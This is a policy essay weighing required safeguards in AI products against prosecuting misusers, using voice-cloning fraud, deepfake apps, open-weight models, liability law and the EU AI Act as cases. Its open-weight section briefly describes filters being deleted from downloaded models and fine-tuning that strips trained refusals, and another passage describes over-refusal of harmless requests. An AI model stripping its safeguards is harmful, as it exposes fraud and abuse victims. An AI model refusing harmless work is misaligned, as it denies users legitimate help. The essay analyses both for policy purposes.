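# Requiring Safeguards in AI Products or Prosecuting Misuse: Effectiveness and Developer Incentives

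## What it means to regulate the product or prosecute the misuser

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI product to do something unlawful or harmful, such as cloning a voice to commit fraud, making sexual images of someone without consent, or attacking computers. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) defines it as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes", which excludes accidents and incompetence. Governments can respond by requiring companies to build protections into their products, finding and punishing the people who misuse them, or making companies pay for misuse they could have prevented. A legislature can combine these approaches, and most of the practical dispute is about how much to rely on each for a given harm.

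In November 2026 a federal judge in Florida sentenced David Anthony Sanchez to 47 months in prison for a fraud using a cloned voice. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Port St. Lucie Man Sentenced to 47 Months in Prison* (2026), Sanchez posed online as the streamer N3ON, signed agreements in the streamer's name, and sent the organisers of a cryptocurrency project an AI-generated recording in which N3ON seemed to confirm that he would take part. The organisers transferred about $260,000 in cryptocurrency, and Sanchez converted much of it into dollars while hiding its source. He pleaded guilty to money laundering and aggravated identity theft, neither of which is specific to AI.

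A fraud of this type runs through several parties before it reaches the victim. A developer builds the voice model. A deployer adapts the model or offers it to others in a product, for instance a website where customers upload a clip and type a script; the developer and the deployer are often one company. The misuser is the person who knowingly turns the product to an unlawful or harmful end. (The EU's AI Act uses different words. As the website AI Standard of Care summarises it, a "provider" develops a system and markets it under its own name, while a "deployer" is an organisation that uses one in its work.)

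Lawmakers could place a rule at any of these points. They could make the developer test the model for misuse before release, or make the deployer confirm that the person whose voice a customer uploads has consented. Such checks are safeguards, which are features or practices that make a product harder to misuse, and companies' choices of safeguards differ considerably. Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* found that four of six companies lacked basic steps against unauthorised cloning. Those four relied on a tick-box, NBC Miami reported. A fifth, Resemble AI, required a live recording, which the testers defeated by playing a clip from a computer. Only Descript made the speaker record a specific statement of consent. Law students tested one of the tick-box services, Speechify, for the Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026).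 They reported that sign-up required only an email address and that the service now also displayed a script for the speaker to read, but never checked the words.

Further along the chain, legislators can punish the misuser or impose duties on the companies that carry messages and payments. In *The Battle Continues* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office announced that 48 attorneys general had urged federal regulators to improve their database on robocall prevention. Anderljung and Hazell point to the US Fair Credit Billing Act, which lets cardholders dispute unauthorised charges above $50 and so gives banks a reason to invest in security. At the end of the chain, a court can order someone to compensate the victim.

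### Whom a rule binds, and when it applies

"Regulate the product or prosecute the misuser" combines two choices. A legislator has to decide whether a rule should bind the company or the individual, and whether it should apply before any harm or only afterwards. The phrase pairs companies with rules that apply before harm and individuals with rules that apply afterwards, but other pairings exist.

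A product mandate is a legal duty to have safeguards or safety procedures, and it applies whether or not anyone has been harmed. *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* (Tran, 2026) gives the example of California's SB 243, which requires operators of companion chatbots to adopt crisis-prevention protocols, make disclosures and prevent sexually explicit content involving minors. Developer liability also binds the company, but a court imposes it after someone has been harmed. Tran also cites *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which the plaintiffs argued that a chatbot was a defectively designed product. They acted for a teenager who took his own life after months of emotionally manipulative conversations with it.

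Misuse enforcement means finding misusers after the fact and prosecuting, suing or banning them. Criminal penalties often cover attempts, so prosecutors can act before a misuser succeeds. Anderljung and Hazell note that an incompetent assassin can still be charged with attempted murder. Similarly, someone who uses a cloned voice in a scam call may have committed a crime even if the target hangs up and loses no money.

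| | Before harm | After harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Rule binds the company** | Product mandate: SB 243 requires chatbot operators to have crisis-prevention protocols | Developer liability: the *Garcia* plaintiffs sued over the design of a chatbot |
| **Rule binds the misuser** | Attempt offences: a prosecutor charges a fraudster whose target never paid | Misuse enforcement: a judge sentenced Sanchez to 47 months in prison |

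Developer liability therefore belongs in the same row as the product mandate, because it targets the product, and in the same column as the prison sentence, because it applies after harm occurs. It lets the company choose its own safeguards but makes it pay if the choice was careless and someone was hurt. The columns record when a court or regulator can act, but the law can influence behavior much sooner. A company that expects lawsuits may add safeguards now, an effect that Lawfare has described for tort law (the civil law under which injured people sue), and a would-be fraudster may consider the risk of prison before acting.

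*Garcia* involves no misuser. When there is one, the plaintiff has more to prove, because the harm came through someone else's decision. Courts often handle this by asking whether the misuse was foreseeable, meaning that a careful developer would have expected it and could have planned for it. The FTC, the US consumer-protection agency, has tried similar reasoning. In February 2024 it sought comment on a rule that would bar firms from supplying a service they know, or have reason to know, impersonators are using to harm consumers. It also has an older theory, "means and instrumentalities" liability, for firms that equip others to deceive. In December 2025 it set aside a 2024 order against Rytr, which makes an AI writing tool. The law firm Hinch Newman writes in *Restrictions Imposed on Use of FTC "Means and Instrumentalities" Liability* that this decision may have narrowed the theory significantly.

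A liability shield protects developers from claims or penalties over what others do with their products. The White House proposed one in March 2026, recommending that states not hold developers liable for third parties' unlawful use of their models. A safe harbour protects only developers that meet stated safety conditions. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, calls it the "carrot" and suggests outside audits and transparency disclosures as the conditions. Private contracts also shift liability. The Future of Life Institute (2026), in a model bill on product liability, objects that frontier developers use them to pass liability to deployers who have limited ability to test the underlying model.

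The boundary between a mandate and liability for other people's conduct is less clear than it appears in the table. Tran expects a duty to build crisis protocols to survive a federal shield, because compliance depends on whether the operator built them. A duty to monitor users and adapt safeguards as their behaviour changes would be easier to attack as a penalty for what the users did. A single statute can also belong in both cells of the company row. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to submit safety plans. It would also have let the attorney general seek damages if a failure of reasonable care led to mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage.

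*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) discusses that bill in a different debate, over whether regulators should target models, uses of AI or the large companies that develop it. "Use-based" regulation mostly puts compliance duties on businesses that use AI lawfully, though it is easy to confuse with prosecuting misuse. Ball and Ramakrishnan think it can be more onerous than rules on models. Punishing fraudsters doesn't require use-based regulation, since identity fraud is already illegal.

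### Prosecution, lawsuits and account bans

On 21 January 2024 thousands of New Hampshire voters received a phone message in a voice like President Joe Biden's, telling them to skip the state's primary election. Within a week the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs had banned the account behind the recording, Fortune (2024) reported. The company's detection tool rated a cleaned-up copy of the audio an 84% match with its technology. In August Lingo Telecom, which transmitted the calls, agreed to pay the Federal Communications Commission $1 million, down from the $2 million the commission first sought, according to WBUR (2024). The commission then fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant who organised the calls, $6 million. Kramer also faced state criminal charges but was acquitted of all of them in June 2025 (NHPR, *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not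 guilty*, 2025).

One set of phone calls led to a ban, two financial penalties and no conviction. In a criminal prosecution, the state must prove its case beyond reasonable doubt, and the defendant may go to prison. In a civil suit, an injured person makes a claim, usually for money, and the standard of proof is lower. The commission's fines resemble a civil suit in that nobody goes to prison, but a public agency brings the case and the money does not go to the people who received the calls. Any monetary sanction is less effective against someone who is judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay for the harm he causes.

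A company can ban an account under its terms of service without going to court, and the ban takes effect at once. But it covers only that company's services. In 2026, testers from the Consumer Federation of America used Speechify to clone Biden's voice from a speech and read the same New Hampshire message. Displacement is the movement of misuse to another tool, site or method when one closes. It affects mandates as much as bans whenever some products fall outside the rule.

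### Hosted services and open-weight models

ElevenLabs could ban a customer because customers had to use its product through its hosted service. A hosted service runs on computers that the developer or deployer controls, and users send requests through a website or a programming interface. With an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and alter the "weights", the trained parameters that determine the model's output.

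With a hosted service, the company can intervene at every stage. Before release, it can remove sexual images from the training data, as OpenAI did for its image generator DALL-E 2, and train the model to refuse certain requests. After release, it can check customers' identities, screen their prompts, block particular outputs and put hidden watermarks in the rest. It can also watch an account over time, which helps because a single request often looks innocent. One phishing email reads much like marketing, but a pattern of them is more suspicious. The company's logs can help the police trace an output to a customer, and if a new kind of abuse appears, the company can patch the model or take it down. These controls can also lead to what researchers now call over-refusal, where a model refuses a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. Anderljung and Hazell give the example of DALL-E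 2 declining to draw Biden announcing his campaign in a funny hat.

Most of these safeguards are lost when users can download the model. A developer can publish filters alongside the weights, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes them as trivial for a user to disable. In early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, this meant deleting a few lines of code. Watermarks that a hosted service adds to its output are absent when the model runs on someone's own machine, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). Refusals trained into the model remain in the downloaded weights, but they are vulnerable to fine-tuning, a further round of training on chosen examples. People have already produced thousands of text models fine-tuned to disable safeguards. Modifying the largest models takes money and expertise,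 so fewer people can do it, but one person who succeeds can share the altered copy with everyone else.

The developer also cannot undo an open release. When OpenAI published its gpt-oss models, it acknowledged that it would be unable to add protections later or revoke access from attackers who altered them. Microsoft released a speech generator on 25 August 2025 and took the code down within two weeks after discovering uses "inconsistent with the stated intent", according to a notice of 5 September on its *VibeVoice* (2025) page. The removal could not affect copies people had already made.

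A mandate on open-weight developers therefore mostly governs decisions made before release, such as what data to train on, which tests to run, and whether to publish at all. Deployers who host an open-weight model for customers can put filters and account checks back, and a legislature could require them to, but those safeguards don't affect a misuser running the model at home. Enforcement against that misuser is also harder because there is no account to ban and no log to request, so investigators have to trace the fraud through the messages and the money.

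### What "effective" can mean

People who call one approach more effective than another sometimes measure effectiveness differently. A policy might reduce the number of attempts, as deterrence is supposed to do and as a consent check does if it makes fraudsters give up. It might instead reduce the harm each attempt does. For example, a label that identifies a recording as synthetic does not stop anyone from sending it, but fewer recipients may pay. Or it might reduce total harm after accounting for displacement and costs, which is the result a legislature should care about most.

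A safeguard can reduce misuse of one product by much more than it reduces total harm. Suppose, as an invented example, that fraudsters make 1,000 attempts a year through one voice-cloning service, at an average loss of $500 each, or $500,000 in all. A consent check cuts attempts on that service by 600, so the operator could fairly report a 60% fall. But if 450 of those attempts move to a downloaded model and cause the same average loss there, 850 attempts remain and losses total $425,000, a true reduction of 15%. If the check also costs honest customers $100,000 in time and abandoned projects, it costs more than the $75,000 of fraud it prevents.

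Anderljung and Hazell put the cost side into a formula. They call the problem the Misuse-Use Tradeoff, since nearly every attempt to stop bad uses also hinders good ones, and they judge a measure by multiplying two ratios:

Value ratio = (number of misuses × average harm) ÷ (number of uses × average benefit)

Targetedness ratio = (% true positives ÷ % false positives) × (average effect on misuses ÷ average effect on uses)

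A true positive here is a misuse that the measure catches, and a false positive is a lawful use that it catches by mistake. (Anderljung and Hazell invert the targetedness ratio at one point in their text, but the version in their formula is the one that fits their argument.) A high result from the formula favours intervening. An app that exists to undress people in photographs has such a high value ratio that even a blunt ban looks reasonable. A general writing assistant has a low one, so a filter on it has to be precise to be worth having. Anderljung and Hazell expect measures that come later in the chain, including punishment, to be better targeted as a rule, because by then someone can see what the user did with the output. Their formula has no term for displacement, so anyone using it would have to lower the "effect on misuses" to allow for people who switch tools.

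The available statistics rarely match any of these quantities. Americans reported losing $3.5 billion to imposter scams in 2025, according to FTC figures cited by the Consumer Federation of America, and reported losses have nearly tripled since 2020. That total includes scams that didn't use AI and omits losses that victims never reported, so a change in it cannot by itself show whether a safeguard or a prosecution worked. Counts of convictions and blocked requests are easier to collect, but they measure what prosecutors and companies do, and both can rise while total harm also rises.

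## The case for punishing misusers and leaving developers free

Some investors, programmers and officials think the law should treat AI misuse like other crime and punish the person who commits it. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups, published a short statement of this view. Perault (2025), in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, observes that no single law regulates how computers are built, yet anyone who commits a crime with one is liable. He would treat AI the same way. Instead of writing rules for model developers, governments would enforce existing laws on fraud, civil rights and consumer protection, and pay to train prosecutors and help agencies share information.

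Perault worries mainly that start-ups cannot afford the lawyers that rules on models would require. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, worries more about the concentration of power. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Howard (2023) responded to a white paper that proposed safety standards for the most capable models. He feared that such standards would leave those models in the hands of a few companies. In March 2026 the White House adopted part of the same position when it recommended that states not penalise developers "for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models".

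### The general-purpose tool

Howard starts from the fact that one model can do almost anything with text. A model that drafts a landlord's rent reminder can also draft a blackmail note, and no design will allow every rent reminder and block every blackmail note. He compares models to computers and to pen and paper, whose makers need not ensure that customers use them only for good. In a later passage quoted by Willison (2024), he adds web browsers, calculators and word processors. Perault compares models to a hammer and to the technical protocols that carry web pages and email, which legislators left alone while the law was used against people who abused them. Howell (2024), in *Regulating AI, Hypothetically and in Reality*, imagines a law that makes a carmaker liable when a suicide bomber drives one of its cars into a market. She argues that such a company would only let people use cars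 that it still controlled.

A product mandate need not demand a guarantee against misuse, which Howard rightly says nobody can give for a general-purpose model. A voice-cloning company could comply with a duty to check consent and still be fooled occasionally, as Resemble AI was. Even if no company can prevent all misuse, a legislature still needs to know how much one can prevent at a reasonable cost. Howell accepts that a carmaker must take due care to make its cars safe for their intended purpose. Governments sometimes go further, as the European Union does by requiring new cars to have immobilisers to prevent theft.

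The comparison also depends on how the developer supplies the model. A pen maker has no contact with the pen after selling it. The maker of a word processor installed on a user's own computer is in a similar position, and the user composes every word. The operator of a hosted model sees each request, including any that reveal a plan to commit fraud, and its own system composes the answer. Tran describes the outputs of generative AI as "co-produced by design and user input", which makes it harder to attribute them to the user alone.

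The comparison fits an open-weight model much better because its developer never sees the requests, though the model still writes the text. Howell's objection is strongest for these models. She argues that developers who must monitor how people use an application, and shut it down if something goes badly wrong, can never give up direct control of it. Such a duty, if read strictly, would prohibit open releases.

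Howard objects to a world in which everyone has to use a hosted service, though he does not deny that a company can control one. Employees of a few companies would have the full model while the public had a restricted version, and anyone else rich or unscrupulous enough would train or steal a copy. He would rather give defenders the strongest tools too, as open-source software has done in computer security. His disagreement with supporters of mandates is therefore partly about whether concentrated power is more dangerous than misuse. His argument is a serious one against rules that would force developers to close their models, but it is much weaker against a rule requiring a hosted voice-cloning service to check consent, since nobody has to withdraw an open model to comply.

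### Harm that depends on context

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a related claim in their 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*. Whether a piece of text does harm often depends on facts outside it. Suppose someone asks for a polite email telling staff to confirm their bank details before payday. A payroll manager and a thief could type the same request, and the harm would depend on who sends the email and where its link leads. A model trained to refuse would obstruct the manager, while one trained to comply would help the thief. More training cannot resolve this, because the request doesn't contain the information needed to tell the two apart. On this view, email providers, banks and the police should do more of the work of preventing harm, since they see what happens next.

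This argument is persuasive for ordinary writing and for much computer code, such as a program that scans a network for weaknesses. It is much less persuasive for content that would be harmful in almost any context. No background fact makes a sexual image of a real child acceptable. Companies also often have more information than a single request provides. When testers used Speechify to copy Joe Biden's voice, the service received a recording of a president and a script telling people not to vote. If the product is an agent that sends emails as well as writing them, its operator can see still more.

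A defender of the context argument can reply that using this information to work out customers' purposes requires a company to read and keep more of what they write, nearly all of it lawful. Telephone companies could detect some fraud by listening to calls, and most people are glad that they don't. This is a good reason to limit monitoring, but it differs from the original objection, because the defender now concedes that the company could often learn a customer's purpose and argues that it shouldn't have to look.

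Context can also favour safeguards, if the law assigns them to whoever knows the setting. A company that runs a homework app knows roughly who its users are, even if the developer of the underlying model doesn't. The White House (2026) otherwise wanted light regulation, but it asked Congress to require AI services "likely to be accessed by minors" to include features that reduce the risks of sexual exploitation and self-harm.

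### Blame and existing crimes

The hammer comparison has a moral side, because a person who attacks someone with a hammer chose to do it and the manufacturer did not. Howell similarly argues that artists would release little if the law held them liable for any offence caused by other people's adaptations. The FTC used this reasoning when it set aside its order against the writing tool Rytr. According to the law firm Proskauer, the agency objected that the order had condemned a service "simply because it potentially could be used in a problematic manner". Elon Musk also put the responsibility on users when he warned in January 2026 that people who made illegal content with his company's chatbot Grok would face consequences.

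This seems correct as an account of who deserves prison, but it doesn't rule out liability for others. A burglar is to blame for a theft, but a security firm that carelessly left the door unlocked may still have to compensate the owner. After the fake Biden calls, regulators penalised Lingo Telecom as well as Steve Kramer. Howell concludes that developers *alone* cannot be responsible for all consequences, which is compatible with making them pay for some.

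A better reply from her side is that liability could be hard to limit. Almost any misuse of a general-purpose model is foreseeable in the loose sense that someone could have imagined it. If that were enough to make developers liable, they could be sued over nearly every crime in which their models played a part, and Howard expects that only big businesses with well-funded legal teams would then build such tools. Whether he is right depends on how narrowly courts define reasonable care.

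Perault adds that existing criminal law already covers misuse, since it contains no exception for AI. Sanchez's conviction for the cloned-voice fraud supports this point. President Donald Trump made a broader version of the claim in September 2026, writing, "We already have tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies!", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

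The claim that misuse is already illegal is weaker for sexual images. In January 2025 Perault listed sharing intimate imagery without consent, alongside fraud, as conduct for which criminals would be liable whatever rules applied to models. A few months later Congress passed the Take It Down Act, which made publishing such images a federal crime, including images made with AI. In its framework, the White House praises the act and asks Congress to consider further federal protection against unauthorised digital copies of a person's voice or likeness. Both measures target use, and Perault allows for new laws that address demonstrated risks, so they do not contradict his position. But they show that existing law did not fully cover such misuse.

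Enforcing a criminal law also requires investigators, evidence and a jury willing to convict. Perault grants that prosecutors may need technical training, and the White House wants more help for law enforcement against AI impersonation scams that target the elderly. Kramer admitted organising the Biden calls, but a jury still acquitted him. The existence of a statute doesn't establish how much the threat of punishment reduces misuse, which is an empirical question. Perault also argues, correctly, that rules on models won't change whether a criminal is liable for fraud, but supporters of safeguards hope the rules will reduce the number of frauds.

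### Which laws age better

The statutes used to convict Sanchez predate convincing voice clones by many years. Technical change can more easily make a law about model design outdated. Perault complains of legislators who classify models by the mathematics used to create them. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* analyses a more recent example, the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that two members of the House of Representatives released in June 2026. The draft would define a frontier model partly by whether the developer used more than 10^26 computational operations to train it. If developers learn to train equally capable models with less computing, those models will fall outside the definition. The drafters anticipated this, and would have a federal official recommend each year, starting by January 2028, whether to update the key definitions.

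This is a good argument against numerical thresholds. It is weaker against a general duty, such as a duty to take reasonable care against foreseeable misuse, because that duty doesn't mention any technology. But a general duty is vague, and a company may not learn what counted as reasonable until a court rules. Laws about conduct also become outdated, as the gap that the Take It Down Act filled suggests.

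Liability shields can also go out of date. Section 230, part of a 1996 US statute, protects online services from liability for material that someone else provides. It counts anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating the material as a provider. That works well enough when a user posts a libel on a forum. Tran explains that it fits a chatbot badly because the user only asked the question, the developer built the model but didn't choose its words, and the model is not a legal person. When a radio host sued OpenAI because ChatGPT had falsely connected him with embezzlement, OpenAI won on ordinary defamation grounds without invoking Section 230. Tran suspects that AI companies avoid testing the statute because a loss might hurt them beyond the one case. A new shield for AI developers would also have to separate the company's contribution from the user's, and Congress would have to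 do this before courts had much experience with such disputes.

### How much immunity

Supporters of this view disagree about how free developers should be. Howard comes closest to full immunity when he writes that if someone misuses a general-purpose tool, "the tool-maker doesn't get in trouble". But he also wants rules on high-risk uses of AI in health care, criminal justice and critical infrastructure. He would require operators to disclose when they connect an AI system to sensitive infrastructure, and would require safety checks before some connections. He also wants society to secure dangerous equipment directly. If a benchtop DNA printer could help someone make a pathogen, he thinks protecting the printers would be a smaller and less invasive task than restricting the world's computers.

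Howard defines "usage" as building a model into a working system, and "development" as training it. By that definition, a law requiring a voice-cloning website to check consent would regulate usage. Perault likewise says that past laws applied to browsers and websites, which people used directly, and not to the underlying protocols. Both positions therefore allow duties on deployers, whereas a policy of only prosecuting misusers would not. The distinction is harder to apply when one company both trains a model and sells access to it.

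The White House's clause would stop states from penalising developers for a third party's unlawful conduct, but would let them keep enforcing generally applicable laws, including fraud laws, against "AI developers and users". A state could presumably still sue a developer that lied to its own customers. Proskauer reads the clause as something like a liability shield, short of full immunity and with unclear limits. The word "penalize" is one source of doubt, because a fine is plainly a penalty but compensation paid to an injured person may not be.

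Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) also notes that the clause restricts only the states, which implies that the federal government could still penalise developers. But CSET suspects the administration would prefer Congress to block the states and then take no action of its own. Under a neighbouring clause, states should not unduly burden the use of AI for activity that would be lawful without it. CSET asks whether this is meant to prevent laws that require models to refuse harmful prompts.

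Other versions of the shield come with conditions. The law firm Jenner & Block, in *Takeaways from the White House's Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, compares the possible shield to the statutory defences that Congress gave gun manufacturers in 2005. Those defences block most suits over crimes committed with guns, with exceptions such as when a manufacturer knowingly broke a law on sales or marketing. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act is closer to a safe harbour. It would shield developers in return for transparency about how they trained their models and about the models' specifications (VentureBeat, 2025). NBC News reported that it would not protect developers who acted recklessly or engaged in wilful misconduct. Lummis's office was mainly concerned with professionals, such as doctors and lawyers, who rely on AI in their work.

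The narrowest version protects a developer from liability unless it knows that a particular customer is misusing the product, or it designed or promoted the product for misuse. The second condition has a precedent in US copyright law. In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), the Supreme Court held that a company that distributed software with the aim of promoting infringement could be liable for its users' infringement, even though the software had lawful uses. A similar rule for AI would normally protect the maker of a general writing assistant, but not the seller of an app that digitally undresses people in photos.

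This version follows most naturally from the arguments above, because a company that has learned what its customer is doing can no longer claim that it cannot know. One weakness is that a company can stay protected by not looking. The "reason to know" wording in the FTC's 2024 proposal addresses this. But what a firm had reason to know depends on what checks it should have made, so a court would again have to decide which safeguards were reasonable.

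### What Congress did with the recommendation

By early December 2026 Congress had not enacted the White House's third-party clause. The framework of 20 March was a list of non-binding recommendations, and it followed at least two failed attempts in Congress to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws. One ended in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. House Republican leaders nevertheless pledged to pass a national law the day the framework was released, and the White House adviser David Sacks said Congress could do it within months, according to the National Law Review's *The Politics of AI Regulation* (2026).

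Even Republican allies departed from the clause. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft, released two days before the framework, would let federal and state attorneys general and private individuals sue developers over defective design or a failure to warn. In the House, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan drafted the Great American AI Act, which would suspend for three years only state laws that specifically regulate model development. States could still regulate how companies distribute and offer AI products. The draft would also require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and hire independent auditors. On 23 July the two introduced the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte's office described as part of the same effort in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists its referral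 to two House committees that day and no later action.

Senate negotiators were considering a proposal further from the White House's position. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that they wanted a duty of care requiring developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The draft would also override state AI laws. By late September the talks had stalled, and no committee action was possible before the November elections, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). In October a House Democrat released a draft that would make it easier for injured people to sue AI developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

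Democrats then won majorities in both chambers for the Congress that begins in January 2027. Democratic senator Hickenlooper (2026) wrote to the two candidates for Senate majority leader, complaining that the Senate was acting too slowly and asking for clear rules to hold AI companies accountable. One of the candidates, Chris Van Hollen, answered with a plan that includes requiring independent evaluation of leading AI companies and making developers liable for the risks their products create (Giella, 2026). Any such bill would go for signature to Trump, who wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

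## The case for requiring safeguards in the product

Supporters of product mandates agree that fraudsters and people who make abusive images deserve punishment, but they doubt that punishment can keep up with the scale of misuse. In January 2026, Members of the European Parliament from several parties called for a ban on apps that digitally undress people. One of them, Kim van Sparrentak, said that police investigation "after the damage is done" could not prevent crimes on this scale (Sumsub, 2026).

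A prosecutor deals with one defendant at a time, while a change to a hosted service affects every user as soon as the operator makes it. Euronews (2026) put worldwide downloads of apps for making sexual deepfakes at more than 705 million. A download is not an offence, and many people will have downloaded more than one app. But if only one download in a thousand led to an unlawful image, police forces would have about 705,000 cases to investigate. Taking an app off the market, or putting a working filter in a general image generator, works even when nobody can identify the user. (It does not work on copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.)

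### Who can prevent misuse most cheaply

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should generally place the cost of an accident on whoever could avoid it most cheaply. Calabresi was mainly concerned with who should pay, but supporters of required safeguards can use the same reasoning to decide who should take precautions.

Suppose, with invented figures, that customers of a voice-cloning service make 2 million clones a year, and that 400 of these are used in scams that cost the victims $2,000 each. A consent check that costs 10 cents per clone, including the customer's time, would cost $200,000 a year. If it prevented 200 scams, after allowing for fraudsters who switch to another tool, each prevented scam would cost $1,000 and save $2,000. If the police spend $5,000 on each investigation, each one would have to prevent five further scams to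 match the check, by imprisoning the fraudster or deterring others. Potential victims are in a worse position to prevent scams because they don't know which of them will be targeted. If a million families each spent a dollar's worth of time agreeing on an emergency password, they would spend $1 million to guard against $800,000 of fraud.

With other figures, the police or the victims could be the ones able to prevent the harm at the lowest cost, and even among companies it is not always the developer. A bank may be better placed to stop a fraudulent payment than the developer whose model wrote the email. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026), a policy brief on sexual deepfakes of politicians, recommends banning the apps that make such deepfakes and placing duties on app stores, payment providers, web hosts and domain registrars. The proposal supports acting before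 the harm occurs, but it divides the work across the whole supply chain.

### Harm that a conviction cannot undo

A court cannot recall a sexual image that strangers have copied, whereas it can order a fraudster to repay what he took if he still has it. Shultz and colleagues searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 Members of the European Parliament and found 50 members "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography. Of these, 46 were women, or about one in six women members.

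That figure includes more than live images. Only eight members had manipulated sexual images online at the time. For 22 members, the audit found pages that linked to an undressing app beside the member's biography or portrait. For 26 members, search engines still listed pages from sites that were no longer online, for example because the authorities had seized the domain. The brief also criticises existing EU rules for relying on victims to find the images and report them. The audit is good evidence that action after publication leaves many people exposed, though it could not test whether a rule on the apps would do better.

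### Why companies may not act alone

Some companies add safeguards voluntarily, as Descript did when it made speakers record a statement of consent. But a company that does this alone may lose customers to a rival with a quicker sign-up. In a hypothetical market with two voice-cloning firms, a consent check costs $1 million to run, and a firm that adds one alone also loses $2 million of profit to its competitor, for a total cost of $3 million. If the law makes both firms add the check, neither loses customers to the other because of it, and each pays only $1 million. Managers who would pay $1 million for a safer product, but not $3 million, should welcome the mandate.

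Companies sometimes support rules on their own products. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that OpenAI backed a California law on chatbots for minors. This fits the argument about competition but is weak evidence for it, since a large company may also favour rules that smaller rivals struggle to afford.

A mandate also creates equal conditions only among the companies that obey it. Shultz and colleagues write that most sexual deepfakes are on small sites, often offshore. The EU's AI Act applies to providers in any country that put systems on the EU market (consolidated text in Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), but a regulator still has to find the operator and collect the fine.

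### Bans and design rules

Legislators can write a mandate in three main forms. A ban or design rule states what a product must or must not do. A performance standard sets a required result and lets the company choose how to achieve it. A procedural duty requires the company to assess risks and follow a plan to reduce them.

Since 2 December 2026 the AI Act has prohibited AI systems that make realistic sexual images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, or that make child sexual abuse material. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added this ban, which covers undressing apps because making such images is their purpose. A general image generator is illegal only if users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images "without requiring significant technical modification" and the provider has failed to install reasonable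 and adequate safeguards. Those safeguards must reliably prevent the images and correct any misuse that the provider observes or that people report.

The recitals, which explain the law's aims, suggest cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering outputs and detecting abuse. They also leave developers free to build the technical capability itself. The ban doesn't cover cartoonish images or clothes try-on apps that don't expose intimate parts.

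The ban also applies to an organisation that uses an AI system to make the forbidden material. But the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for purely personal purposes, so a teenager who uses AI to undress a classmate in a photograph falls under national criminal law. The European Parliament and Council state that the ban does not prevent prosecution. For this harm, EU law therefore combines requirements for companies with punishment for people who misuse AI.

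The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. Large companies face the higher of the two amounts, and small or medium-sized companies the lower (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). An undressing site with a turnover of €1 million would therefore be fined at most €70,000, although the authorities could also order it off the EU market.

Nobody yet knows how well the ban works. Tech Policy Press' *EU lawmakers move to ban AI nudifiers but enforcement remains unclear* reported that in June 2026 a national communications regulator said the EU had not fully settled how the ban would be enforced in practice, including how national authorities and the EU's AI Office would divide the work. Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026) reported that the European Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines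 until 8 January 2027.

California's SB 243, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), allows companion chatbots but regulates some of their features. It covers anyone who offers Californians a chatbot that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, whatever the company's size. It exempts customer-service bots, along with video-game characters and smart speakers that meet certain conditions. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must say that it is not one. The operator must also publish and maintain a protocol on suicide and self-harm that includes referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service.

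When the operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must also remind the user every three hours to take a break, and the operator must take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images. The act itself sets no government fine, but someone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction, legal fees and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. SB 243 mostly protects users from the product, so its success or failure would be little evidence of how well design rules stop deliberate misuse.

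Governor Gavin Newsom signed a stricter law, SB 1119, on 10 September 2026. According to Xinhua's *California tightens child safety rules for social media, AI chatbots* (2026), the law requires child-safety risk assessments and independent audits. It also limits children by default to one hour of continuous use and two hours a day. Lecher adds that operators must alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm.

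### Performance standards

American rules on child-resistant packaging are an example of a numerical performance standard outside AI. A typical package passes if, in tests, at least 80% of young children fail to open it within ten minutes and at least 90% of older adults succeed. Without the figure for adults, a manufacturer could comply by selling a bottle that nobody can open. An equivalent for AI would limit both the share of harmful requests a model fulfils and the share of harmless ones it refuses.

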